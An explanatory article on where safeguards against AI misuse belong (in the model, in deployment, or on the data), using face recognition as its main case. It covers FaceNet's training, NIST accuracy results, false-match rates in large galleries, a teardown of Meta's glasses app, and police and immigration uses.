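# Safeguards in AI models against misuse that depends on outside data: the case of face recognition

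## Two kinds of misuse, and where a safeguard can sit

Face recognition software measures how similar the faces in two pictures are to estimate whether they belong to the same person. For example, the Photos app on Apple's phones and computers finds the faces in a user's library and groups the pictures of each person. Apple says the whole process runs on the device, typically overnight while it charges. The app does not supply the names, so the user has to type them in.

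US immigration officers use the same kind of software on strangers. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes Mobile Fortify, an app that officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection carry on their phones. An officer points the camera at someone, and the app returns biographical details and shows whether the person is under an order of removal from the country. It searches faces from government databases that hold more than 1.2 billion images, according to *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (Bloomberg News, 2026).

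A newer app extends the method to local police who work on ICE's behalf. According to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026), it compares a scanned face with more than 250 million government records, including visa records and records from the service that checks travellers' identities on international flights. The officer then receives either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person, or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), keeps every photo for 15 years, including those of any US citizens scanned.

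The album and the police app use similar techniques. Modern face recognition turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for two photos of one person, and looks for the closest entries in a gallery, the stored set of reference faces. The most visible difference is in the gallery. Apple's software builds one from the people who appear often in a single user's pictures. Mobile Fortify uses matching technology from NEC, a Japanese electronics company, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Its faces and the names attached to them come from the government. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy group, told NPR that the police app "wouldn't work if they didn't have databases" of pictures to compare against. Apple and NEC built different models, though, so comparing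 the two cases cannot show how much of the difference comes from the database alone.

A model, in AI, is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples and only in small part from rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the program does its task well. Anyone who has the weights and the ordinary software for running them has the model. External data is information that the weights do not store and that somebody connects to the model when using it, such as a face database, the results of a web search or a file of purchased records. The family album is external data too, because Apple trained its network partly on pictures of paid participants from around the world, and the relatives it sorts on a given phone need not have been among them.

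A face-matching model compares pictures and does not contain any stranger's name or address. The harm a stalker could do with it depends on information that an engineer examining the model alone would not have.

### Harm in the output and harm in the combination

Misuse means using a working model for a harmful purpose. It differs from error, in which the system fails at its task, as when an app matches a face to the wrong record and officers detain the wrong person. Cox reports that Mobile Fortify has made mistakes, so this risk is real. An example of misuse is a stalker who photographs a woman on a train and uses software that correctly identifies her, and a more accurate model would only help the stalker more.

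In some misuse, which can be called misuse by content, the output is harmful whatever anyone does with it. The standard example is AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) mostly argue for putting safeguards outside the model, but they treat this material as an exception and say that training models to refuse requests for it is important. They put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text in the same class. That example is less clear, because a passage that infringes copyright when one person uses it is lawful for someone with a licence. No such fact about the user could make child sexual abuse material acceptable, so a person or program can judge it harmful from the output alone.

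In misuse by combination, by contrast, each of the model's outputs is harmless until somebody combines it with other data. The statement "These two photographs show the same person" is harmless if both photographs come from a wedding, but it identifies a protester if one comes from a visa file and the other was taken at a protest. Phishing emails are similar, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, because the text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline while the malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model that wrote the email never received.

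Misuse can depend on outside data other than faces. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that were given summaries of forum users' posts, stripped of names and handles, and identified many of the users by searching the web. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warns that AI can assemble "individually innocuous" records of movements, web browsing and associations, which the US government can buy without a warrant, into a picture of anyone's life. He gives this as a reason for refusing to let his company's models serve mass domestic surveillance (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). A panel convened by the US director of national intelligence had already written in January 2022 that commercially available information "can reveal sensitive and intimate information"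 about people's private behaviour and social connections, as CBS News reported when the government released the panel's report in 2023.

The line between the two kinds is not always easy to draw. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images of people who had not consented as another exception, alongside child abuse material. They moved the example to the other kind after a reader objected that nothing available to the model shows whether the person in the picture consented. The same picture could be harmful or harmless, depending on a fact outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor added that many developers don't let their models generate any nudes and that this is a worthwhile trade, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd. Refusals in the model can therefore still be an option when a misuse works by combination, but they will block harmless requests along with harmful ones,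 and somebody has to judge whether that loss is bearable. Many developers have accepted it for nude images, but accepting it for sorting family photos would remove a feature that a great many people use.

### Six places for a safeguard

A safeguard can act at several points between when a developer collects training examples and when an officer acts on a match. These points fall into three levels.

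A model-level safeguard is a protection that the developer builds into the model by training or design. The developer can leave certain material out of the training data so that the model never learns a particular skill or subject. The developer can also train the model to refuse, by showing it many examples of requests it should decline until it declines similar ones on its own. A bare face-matching network takes in a picture and puts out a list of numbers, so it receives no request to decline. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text, does receive a request ("who is this?") and can decline it. These protections are part of the weights, so a copy of the model on a stranger's laptop starts out with the same gaps in its knowledge and the same refusals as the original.

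A deployment-level safeguard is a rule or control on who uses a model, for what, and under what supervision. Three of the six places are at this level. Many developers host their models, meaning that they keep the weights on their own servers and answer requests over the internet. A host can run filters, which are separate programs that check each request and each answer, and can keep logs for people to review later. Narayanan and Kapoor consider reviewing logs much easier than judging requests one at a time, because a reviewer can weigh all of an account's queries together, and there may be hundreds. A host can also set rules about who may have an account. According to Amodei's statement, Anthropic cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Filters and access rules both depend on hosting, because users can run an open-weights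 model, one whose weights anyone can download, without either.

The remaining place for a safeguard at the deployment level is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model to work. Laws, contracts and internal policies can all bind it. One such rule would require police to have grounds for stopping a person before scanning the person's face. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told NPR that it was unclear whether police need such grounds. The European Union's AI Act puts some duties on the deployers of high-risk systems, but *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) describes them as mainly procedural, such as keeping records and ensuring human oversight. They do not test whether the organisation has the capacity or the incentives to use the system responsibly. Contracts can go further where the developer has the bargaining power. Amodei's statement described a dispute over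 one such contract. Anthropic's agreements with the US Department of War had never covered mass domestic surveillance, and the department said that it would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use".

A data-level safeguard is a rule or control on how people collect, keep, sell or link the data they combine with a model. The 15-year retention period for police scans is a permissive example, and a law requiring agencies to get a warrant before buying location records would be a stricter one. The developer's choice of training data belongs to the model level because it changes the model's weights but not the visa files or the data brokers' records.

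Each place gives the people or programs that work there different information to go on:

| Place | Level | Information available there | Information missing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Model | The examples from which the model will learn | Who will use the model, and what they will join to it |
| Trained refusals | Model | The words and images in the current exchange | The user's real identity and purpose, and what happens to the answer |
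| Filters on a hosted model | Deployment | Each request and answer and, with logs, the history of an account | Whatever the user does elsewhere, with another model or a private database |
| Access rules | Deployment | The customer's identity and stated purpose | Whether the stated purpose is the true one |
| Rules on the deployer | Deployment | The organisation's task, legal powers, staff and supervision | Private individuals acting alone, and uses that the organisation conceals |
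| Rules on the data | Data | What the records contain, who holds them and who may link or buy them | Which model someone will run on them, and copies that have already escaped |

The gaps in the last column matter little for misuse by content, because the output alone is enough to identify the misuse. They matter a great deal for misuse by combination, because a face match may be dangerous due to the name attached to the reference photo, the absence of any lawful ground for the search, or the searcher's intentions towards the person. No single row of the table covers all of these.

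### Three views and the two questions that divide them

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main safeguards belong where the model is used. So does Terren, who would have regulators ask where a system is in use, by whom, for what purpose and with what oversight. A second view is that the main safeguards belong on the data, because a model has nothing to link without a gallery of named faces or a market in personal records, and that the law should therefore control the galleries and the market. A third view is that the developer should build the main safeguards into the model, because the model does the linking and a single developer's decision reaches every user at once.

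Few people hold any of these views without qualification. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to behave well is not useless. Cullen (2024), replying to them in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, wrote that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the context of use, and that choosing between them takes skill. The practical dispute is over which safeguard to rely on most, which affects where a regulator should look first and which precautions a developer should have to take before releasing a model.

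The choice between restricting models and controlling databases depends on two questions of fact. One is whether the power to identify people comes from the model or from the data. If nearly all of it comes from the data, a better model adds little to what a named database already allows, and restricting models would take a lot away from ordinary users for a small gain in privacy. If better models can find people in scattered material that no one organised for the purpose, as the work on forum profiles suggests, controls on databases will miss part of the problem.

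The other question is whether a model can tell what its answer will be used for. Sometimes the wording of a request or the earlier conversation reveals its purpose, and a model might then refuse the stalker and help the family historian. If both send the same photograph with the same words, the model has to treat them alike. The protection a trained refusal can give depends on how often requests reveal their purpose and how easily a determined user can disguise it.

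## How one face model sorts a photo album or identifies a stranger

A program that sorts holiday pictures and a program that looks up a stranger both find the faces in a picture, straighten each face, turn it into an embedding, and compare embeddings. In the last step, the album program compares faces from the owner's pictures with one another, while the lookup program compares one new face with a gallery of faces that somebody has already collected and labelled.

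### From a picture to a score

In the first step, detection, a small network scans the picture and returns a box around each face, which cuts away the background and clothes. Alignment then shifts, scales and sometimes rotates the crop until the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard places. Without it, a tilted head would change the numbers that the next step produces, even though the person is the same. That step, embedding, usually needs the largest network and turns the crop into a list of numbers that always has the same length, which biometrics engineers call a template. According to Liguori (2026), in *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, a summary of a conference session, the template is invertible, meaning that someone who has it can work back towards a likeness of the face.

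The program compares two faces without a network by calculating a similarity score from their lists of numbers. If the score reaches a threshold, the program treats the two faces as one person.

A raw score means little without knowing how often photographs of two different people score that high. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from NIST, the US standards institute that tests these programs, warns against reading a score as the probability of a match and notes that developers choose their own scales, some from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, compares two algorithms' scores for a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 scored the pair at 0.41, a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high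 on it. An algorithm from 2014 gave the pair a higher score, 0.56, but failed to match them because about one in 500 pairs of different people reach that score on it.

The false match rate is the proportion of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold. The system's owner controls this rate by choosing the threshold. A higher threshold lowers the rate but causes more missed matches.

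### How training produces an embedding

Google's FaceNet is old for the field, but it shows the principle clearly. Earlier researchers trained a network to sort faces into a fixed list of known people, then used the numbers from a middle layer, hoping they would also suit new faces. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) optimized the distances between faces directly.

Their training examples come in threes. An anchor a is a photo of some person, a positive p is a different photo of the same person, and a negative n is a photo of somebody else. Training aims to make this true for every such triplet:

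‖E(a) − E(p)‖² + α < ‖E(a) − E(n)‖²

Here E(x) is the embedding of photo x, a list of 128 numbers. The expression ‖u − v‖² is the squared distance between two lists u and v, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. The margin α is a fixed gap, which Schroff and colleagues set at 0.2. The squared distance between the two photos of one person must therefore be at least 0.2 smaller than the squared distance between the photos of two different people. The network also scales every embedding to length 1, so each face is a point on the surface of a sphere in 128 dimensions, and squared distances run from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones.

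The loss is the number that training pushes down. It adds up how badly each triplet breaks the rule:

L = Σᵢ max(0, ‖E(aᵢ) − E(pᵢ)‖² − ‖E(aᵢ) − E(nᵢ)‖² + α)

Σ adds up the contributions of all the triplets, which are indexed by i, and max(0, …) sets the contribution to zero for any triplet that already obeys the rule. Suppose two photos of one woman are 0.5 apart and a photo of her neighbour is 0.6 from the anchor. The triplet contributes 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, and training adjusts the weights to pull the woman's photos together and push the neighbour's away. If the neighbour's photo had been 0.9 away, the sum would have been negative and the triplet would not have changed the weights.

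Most random triplets are useless, because most people look nothing like each other, so Schroff and colleagues searched each batch of about 1,800 faces for difficult triplets. Early in training, the very hardest negatives could make the network give the same output for every face. Every distance is then zero, and every triplet contributes exactly 0.2 to the loss. They therefore preferred negatives that were farther from the anchor than the positive was, but still inside the margin, like the neighbour at 0.6.

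Training used between 100 and 200 million face crops of about 8 million people. The loss depends only on whether two photos show the same person, so an arbitrary number for each person would work as well as a name.

Schroff and colleagues also tested the network on people it had not trained on. A network that had only memorised the 8 million people in its training data would have been of little use to the owner of an album. The tests used about a million held-back images of other people and three personal photo collections with about 12,000 images in all. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public test of whether two photos show the same person, the network was right 99.63% of the time, a record then.

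### Three tasks on one distance

Schroff and colleagues point out that once the embedding exists, the familiar tasks become simple operations on it. Verification, or checking whether two photos show the same person, means comparing the distance between their embeddings to a threshold. In a set of example pairs with difficult lighting and head positions, a threshold of 1.1 on the squared distance correctly classified every pair.

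To identify whose face is in a new image, the program measures the distance from that face to each face in the gallery, takes the nearest one or few, and reads whatever labels the gallery has for them.

Clustering needs no labels. One standard method starts with each face in an album as its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until those remaining are too far apart. Each final group should contain one person. When the album's owner labels a group "Grandma", the album gains a labelled gallery, and recognizing her in the next photo is a small identification search. The album program can therefore identify people too, but only those its owner has already named.

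### What a large gallery does to a small error rate

A rate of one false match in a million comparisons is safe enough for unlocking a phone, and Grother notes that Apple claims about that rate for Face ID. But searching a gallery involves many comparisons at once, so a false match is more likely.

Call the false match rate f and the number of comparisons N. Each comparison of two different people avoids a false match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, meaning that the result of one makes no difference to the odds of any other, all N avoid it with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

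1 − (1 − f)^N

When N × f is much smaller than 1, the chance of a false match is close to N × f, so a gallery ten times larger makes a false match about ten times as likely. Grother gives the example of a casino with a gallery of 500 known cheats. If f is one in a million, an honest visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of matching someone in the gallery, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce five false alarms.

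The table applies the formula to a search for someone who is not in the gallery, with f set to one in a million. The largest gallery is on the scale of the collection that the US company Clearview AI has built from pictures on the web.

| Images in the gallery | False matches to expect | Chance of at least one | False match rate that keeps the chance at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
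| 12 million | 12 | 99.9994% | 1 in 12 billion |
| 70 billion | 70,000 | practically 100% | 1 in 70 trillion |

A search of 12 million faces at this setting almost always wrongly matches at least one stranger to the person in the photo. To reduce the chance of this to 0.1%, the operator needs f to be about 8.3 in 100 billion, roughly 12,000 times lower than one in a million.

Sorting an album also takes many comparisons. A program that clusters 2,000 faces may have to compare each with every other, which makes 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 pairs, about twice as many as searching a million-image gallery for one face. At a false match rate of one in a million, the owner should expect at most two false matches, because pairs that show the same person cannot produce one. Such an error might put two cousins in one pile, and the owner can see the mistake and split the pile.

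Storage does little to limit the size of a gallery. Schroff and colleagues store each face in 128 bytes, one for each number in the list. At that size, 70 billion faces take about 9 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk. The 12 million faces in the middle row take about 1.5 gigabytes.

### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and all have the same odds. Real searches depart from these assumptions in several ways, some of which make the formula's estimate too high and others too low.

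Every comparison in a search uses the same new photo, which engineers call the probe, so a poor probe can cause many false matches at once. Grother shows that a face of only 32 by 24 pixels can score high against a different person, and that false matches become more common as a head turns away from the camera. Because false matches cluster in searches with poor probes, the formula overstates the share of searches that return a false match, for a given average false match rate, and understates how many wrong faces those searches return.

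Some faces in a gallery also resemble each other because they belong to siblings, including twins. About 3.2% of US births in 2022 were twins, triplets or larger sets, according to Grother, and face algorithms usually score photos of two identical twins as high as two photos of one person. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that larger galleries tend to produce higher scores because they contain more people who look alike.

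The false match rate also varies between groups of people. Grother gives figures for one algorithm from 2023, at a single threshold that should have let through about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

How much harm this does depends on who is in the gallery. In Grother's invented example, a gallery holds 20,000 people from group A, whose members falsely match each other once in 100,000 comparisons, and 80,000 from group B, where the rate is once in 10 million. There are no false matches between the groups. A search for an unenrolled member of A then has about a 20% chance of returning a false match (20,000 × 0.00001), compared with 0.8% for an unenrolled member of B. If police search for 1,000 such people from each group, they get about 200 false matches from A and 8 from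 B, although A makes up only a fifth of the gallery. A single false match rate for the whole system would hide this difference.

Some algorithms do not follow the formula. They adjust their scores for the size of the gallery, so the chance of a false match stays roughly constant as the gallery grows, but they miss more true matches.

### What NIST finds on large galleries

Developers send NIST compiled programs, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers have never had. The tests were formerly called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). NIST has since split the programme in two and calls the recognition part the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* page.

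NIST measures two error rates. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that do not return the right person. The false alarm rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reported that the best algorithm, searching a gallery of 12 million police mugshots, ranked the right person first in all but 0.45% of searches. At a threshold that allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 searches, the three algorithms listed missed between 10.7% and 15.8% of the people they should have found. In almost all of the extra misses, the right face ranked first but scored below the threshold.

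*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports that by early 2021 the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. Part of the improvement came from NIST removing images that didn't belong in the test, such as tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, the two best algorithms missed the right person in 3% to 5% of searches, and all the others did so in more than 8%.

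Those two algorithms performed well until the threshold was tightened to allow about one false alarm in 400 searches, and then their misses rose quickly. Grother and colleagues calculate that this point corresponds to one false match in about 5 billion comparisons, if the algorithm compares faces one by one. By the formula above, a false alarm rate of 0.1% requires one in 12 billion, which is slightly stricter than the point where the best algorithms of 2021 began to perform worse.

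Newer results show further gains but the same limit. Grother (2025), in *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, reported lower miss rates for mugshot searches than in 2018, but said that the error curve "hits a wall" where high-scoring strangers mix with true matches, and raised twins as a possible cause. In June 2026 Grother described the same pattern for 12 million mugshots and attributed it to siblings and twins, and to people recorded under two identities. When one person is in the gallery twice under different names, a correct match counts as a false alarm. Some of the remaining error therefore comes from the records, and a better model would not remove it.

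Grother and colleagues found in 2021 that the rate of missed matches generally rose only slowly as a gallery grew to 12 million people. They also enrolled early photos of 3.1 million adults and searched with photos taken up to 18 years later. For every algorithm, the passage of time raised miss rates considerably more than the millions of extra faces did. Children are even harder to match as they grow up. Grother reports that one commercial algorithm from 2024, searching a gallery of 1.6 million people, had miss rates of 15.5% for girls and 22.3% for boys who were enrolled as young teenagers and whose new photo was taken ten years later.

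For the June 2026 talk, ten algorithms searched for Grother's own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people, using other pictures of him, most of them taken later and in worse conditions. They ranked the portrait first, with a high score, for photos that included a full profile from 2014, a face in shadow, and a picture from 2021. For one picture, all ten ranked it outside the top 50. For another, only one algorithm found it, at rank 15. These results cover one man's face and are not a measured rate, but they suggest how far the technology has moved beyond the posed frontal portrait.

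In the same talk, Grother says that a search with a leading recent algorithm will succeed if the photo is not too old, manipulated or poor in quality, and if the person is in the database.

Face recognition is less accurate when people walk past a camera instead of posing, but it is improving fast. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same videos. In an airport concourse, with a gallery of 48,000 people, misses fell from 35% to 5%. In television footage of celebrities, they fell from 62% to 20%, although that gallery held only 935 people and the test allowed ten times as many false positives. The celebrities often faced away from the camera, and their reference photos were uncontrolled too, so picture quality mattered more than gallery size in this test. Recognition was still possible at 300 metres through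 heavily turbulent air, but it became much less accurate from 650 metres.

### Why a ranked list can help where a threshold cannot

The strict threshold rejects correct matches that have low scores. Alternatively, the program can use no threshold and list the most similar faces in order for a person to review. NIST calls this use "investigation" and the automatic kind "identification," or "lights-out" when nobody reviews the result.

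Whether a search should return a fixed number of candidates or only those above a threshold depends mostly on the number of searches. In 2018, Grother and colleagues contrasted a detective, who can look at 50 candidates for a single crime-scene photo, with a licensing office that receives tens of thousands of photos a day and so needs a threshold that keeps most searches from returning anyone. In a gallery of 12 million faces, a threshold that allows one false match per million comparisons returns about 12 strangers per search. If the suspect is enrolled, the right face is probably also among the candidates and near the top, and the detective can check all 13 in an hour at most. At 10,000 searches a day, the same threshold returns about 120,000 strangers a day.

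If the suspect is not in the gallery, the program still returns a full list, because some faces are always the most similar. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in that case at 100%, so the reviewer is the only protection against a false match. Police arrested two innocent men, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, after face searches had pointed to them.

Human reviewers are not very good at catching false matches between unfamiliar faces. Grother summarises research in which algorithms outperform people at matching strangers, especially when the people are tired, untrained, hurried or looking at an ethnic group they rarely see. People do better with faces they know well, so the owner of a family album is well placed to spot the program's mistakes, while an investigator checking a list of strangers is often worse at the task than the program that made the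 list. The investigator can, however, use other information, such as where the candidate was on the day of the crime, and a careful one treats the list as a set of leads. How carefully investigators check is up to the police force and does not depend on the model.

Researchers have also looked for ways to tell whether the top candidate is the person in the photo. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) relies on the fact that many galleries hold several photos of each person. The top candidate's other photos should also rank near the top if the match is right, and be scattered further down if it is a chance resemblance. A classifier trained on those ranks could tell the two cases apart with four face-matching programs, on mugshot-quality photos as well as blurred and low-resolution ones. It was about equally accurate across demographic groups. The method would not help with a gallery that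 has only one passport picture of each person.

### A test with an empty gallery and a gallery of one

Apple's album and the immigration officers' app run on different models, but an experiment with Meta's smart glasses shows what difference the gallery makes when the model stays the same. Buchodi took apart the Android version of the phone app that the glasses connect to and found every stage of a face-recognition pipeline in it (*Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, 2026).

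The app had three models, totaling about 100 megabytes. A 3.4-megabyte detector found the faces, a 117-kilobyte model cropped and aligned them, and a 96-megabyte model turned each face into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. Their designs resembled publicly available ones, though Meta's embedding model appeared to be larger than the public version. The app stored each embedding in 8,192 bytes, 64 times the size of FaceNet's, and scaled it to length 1, as FaceNet does. A small database could store people's names and the faces linked to them, and its index could find the stored embedding nearest to a given one.

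Buchodi then ran the app's own recognition routine twice, using a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault as the test photo. In the first run, with an empty index, the app found the face, computed the embedding, and found no match. It saved the cropped face and its embedding in a folder called NameTagsPending and displayed no message. In the second run, with one embedding in the index, the phone displayed the notification "Person recognized" with Foucault's name, and the app saved nothing in the folder.

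Both runs used the same models, code and phone. The only difference was a single entry in the index, which let the system name a man whose face was otherwise unknown. The test doesn't measure accuracy, because with a gallery of one person and a good studio portrait, the model had no chance to mistake one person for another. It does show how the parts connect and that they work.

Buchodi cautioned that the test did not show that the feature worked for ordinary users. The routine ran because Buchodi called it directly. The recognition screens did not appear on a normal account, the page that the notification should have opened was missing from the app, and Buchodi never saw Meta send names or faces to the phone.

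Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reported that face recognition code had been in Meta's smart glasses app since January, although Meta had said publicly that it had made no final decision about face recognition. The company removed the code one day after the magazine WIRED reported on it, and denied that the timing was related. Miller (2026), in *Meta Quietly Removes Face-Recognition Code From Its Smart Glasses App*, also reported the removal.

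Buchodi infers that the name of the pending faces folder means "faces pending a name", and the contents support this. A photo of a stranger stored with that stranger's embedding is a gallery entry that lacks only a label. If someone added the label months later, the app could identify every earlier sighting of that person. A gallery can therefore grow through ordinary use and include people who never uploaded a photo anywhere.

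### What the weights fix and what the gallery fixes

The weights determine how well the program tells faces apart. This includes how well it handles bad light, a turned head or ten years of ageing, and in which groups it confuses people with one another. Everyone who uses the same model gets the same strengths and faults, whether they are sorting an album or running a search for the police. The weights contain no list of people to find, so even a perfect model could not name anyone if the index were empty.

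The gallery supplies whatever information somebody has attached to each face, which need not be a name. NIST's examples include "Bob on LinkedIn", a traveller with a date and a flight number, and "Unknown seen London 2005-07-07". A match with the last places a person in London on that day without identifying them.

The gallery also limits whom a search can find, since the program can correctly identify only people enrolled in it. The program can misidentify anyone the camera sees, and this risk grows with the number of faces in the gallery and the number that resemble the person. The operator controls the remaining settings, the threshold and the length of the candidate list, and decides who reviews the results.

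The embeddings in a gallery work only with the model that made them, and Grother and colleagues saw no prospect in 2018 of a standard format that all developers would share. An agency that buys a new model must therefore run its stored photographs through it to make new embeddings. An operator that deletes only the embeddings, as Facebook did with its users' face templates, can also make new ones as long as it keeps the photographs.

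A new model can also find matches in an old gallery that earlier models missed. The algorithms of 2014 failed to match the two photographs of John Lennon, but by 2025 newer ones matched the same photographs easily. Someone whose blurred or badly angled picture has sat unmatched in a database for years can be found after the owner updates the software, even if nobody has added a record.

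## The case for safeguards where the model is used

The operator of a face search chooses the gallery, the threshold and the people who review the results. The network that compares the faces receives no information about these choices. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think most misuse of AI also depends on context that the model lacks. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, with the organisations that use it and the systems its output passes through.

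### A request without its setting

*AI safety is not a model property* begins its argument with phishing emails, which trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person. The model has access only to the ordinary text of the email, not to the linked page.

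A model that writes such emails for marketers and office workers will also write them for criminals, and refusing would turn all of them away. Refusing some of the time does not help. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests with a certain wording comes from a criminal, and that the model refuses half of these requests at random. For each criminal's request it stops, it also refuses 999 honest ones on average. Better training cannot improve that ratio if nothing in the requests separates the two groups.

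Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its own rules. They think jailbreaks may be fixable. But a phisher who asks for a polite reminder about a deadline is not asking the model to break any rule, so even a model that followed its rules perfectly would help.

They find the same pattern in propaganda and biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about general laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to reliably withhold help. The biology example is weaker than the phishing one because a request that names a dangerous pathogen reveals something about its purpose, and a model can refuse that request and still answer questions about growing yeast.

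The essay's correction on intimate images matters more for faces than its exception for child sexual abuse material. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a blanket refusal of nudes, but not of emails, because wrongly refusing a nude costs less than wrongly refusing an email. Their reasoning can be written as a formula. Let p be the share of harmful requests among those that look alike, H the harm that each of these does, and B the benefit of each harmless one. A blanket refusal is worthwhile when

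p × H > (1 − p) × B

For office emails, p is tiny and B is substantial. For nudes, H is very high and many developers consider B low. Without context, a model cannot refuse selectively, so the choice is between refusing everything and refusing nothing. The answer can differ between two functions of the same software. For example, H is much higher for naming a stranger from a street photo than for grouping the pictures on a user's own phone.

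Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their attacker now uses AI to scan social media for personal details, pick targets, write to them, and exploit their accounts with stolen credentials. They say that none of these tasks is inherently malicious. That is plausible for the first three but hard to accept for the last. The plan that connects the tasks exists only in the attacker's own code.

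Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model could judge its users' intentions better if it had extensive access to their personal information, but that this would violate least privilege, the security principle that a program should get only the access it needs. The information could then leak. For example, a face recognition service that asked all its users why they were looking for someone would build up a record of who was looking for whom.

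They grant that training models to refuse has reduced harmful and biased output and made misuse harder for casual wrongdoers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restricting what companies release depends on a single chokepoint, and that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences across society, such as AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They acknowledge that restricting access might help in the short run, and that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, which the US federal government does badly.

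*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes model alignment as one part of a broad portfolio of defences, and resilience as the most neglected part. This wording leaves more room for safeguards in the model than the title of the 2024 essay does, although the priority is the same.

### The same kind of software under four sets of rules

Face matching is an extreme case of missing context. The network receives a cropped face and returns numbers, and the crop can be identical whether a father, a detective or a stalker took the picture.

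Unlocking a phone is the narrowest use. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the phone projects thousands of invisible dots to map the face in depth, turns the map and an infrared picture into a mathematical representation, and compares it with the data the owner enrolled. The person scanned is whoever is trying to use the phone. Nobody checks the result, but if the phone wrongly rejects its owner, they can type a passcode. Apple says the face data never leaves the device.

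When police search suspects' photos, they are usually looking for someone they have already connected with a crime. They can submit a picture from a surveillance camera to an FBI system and receive between 2 and 50 candidates, according to a 2016 summary by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. The system then held over 30 million photos. By July 2023, searches ran against more than 65 million criminal photos, according to FBI slides, which label the result an investigative lead and not a positive identification, so a detective still has to establish who the person is. The FBI's own face recognition unit could search more than 641 million photos by 2019, including those in 21 state databases, according to GAO findings from that year reported in Security Magazine's *FBI Using More Facial Recognition Technology to Fight Crime*.

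Police using live face recognition cameras in a street scan everyone who walks past to find the few people on a list. London's Metropolitan Police draws up a watchlist for each deployment and immediately deletes the face data of passers-by who match nobody on it. An officer looks at each alert before deciding whether to stop someone. In the year to September 2025, the force reported more than three million faces scanned, 962 arrests and ten false alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which is worrying, though the sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

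Much of this accuracy comes from the short watchlist. If each watchlist held 10,000 people, checking three million passers-by took 30 billion comparisons, and ten false alerts amount to one for every three billion comparisons. If the force had compared the same crowd with 12 million mugshots, using the same software and threshold, a simple estimate that treats comparisons as independent gives about 12,000 false alerts.

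Mobile Fortify, the app that US immigration officers carry, has no such limit. An officer can scan anybody in the street against more than 1.2 billion images, and the result goes straight to that officer. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a US campaign group that leads a coalition against the app, a privacy analysis by the Department of Homeland Security indicates that people cannot opt out. Bloomberg News reported that agents have used the database while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. One protester said in January 2026 that she lost her membership of Global Entry, which speeds travellers through US border checks, after an agent scanned her face. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that opposes the app, lists that report among its sources.

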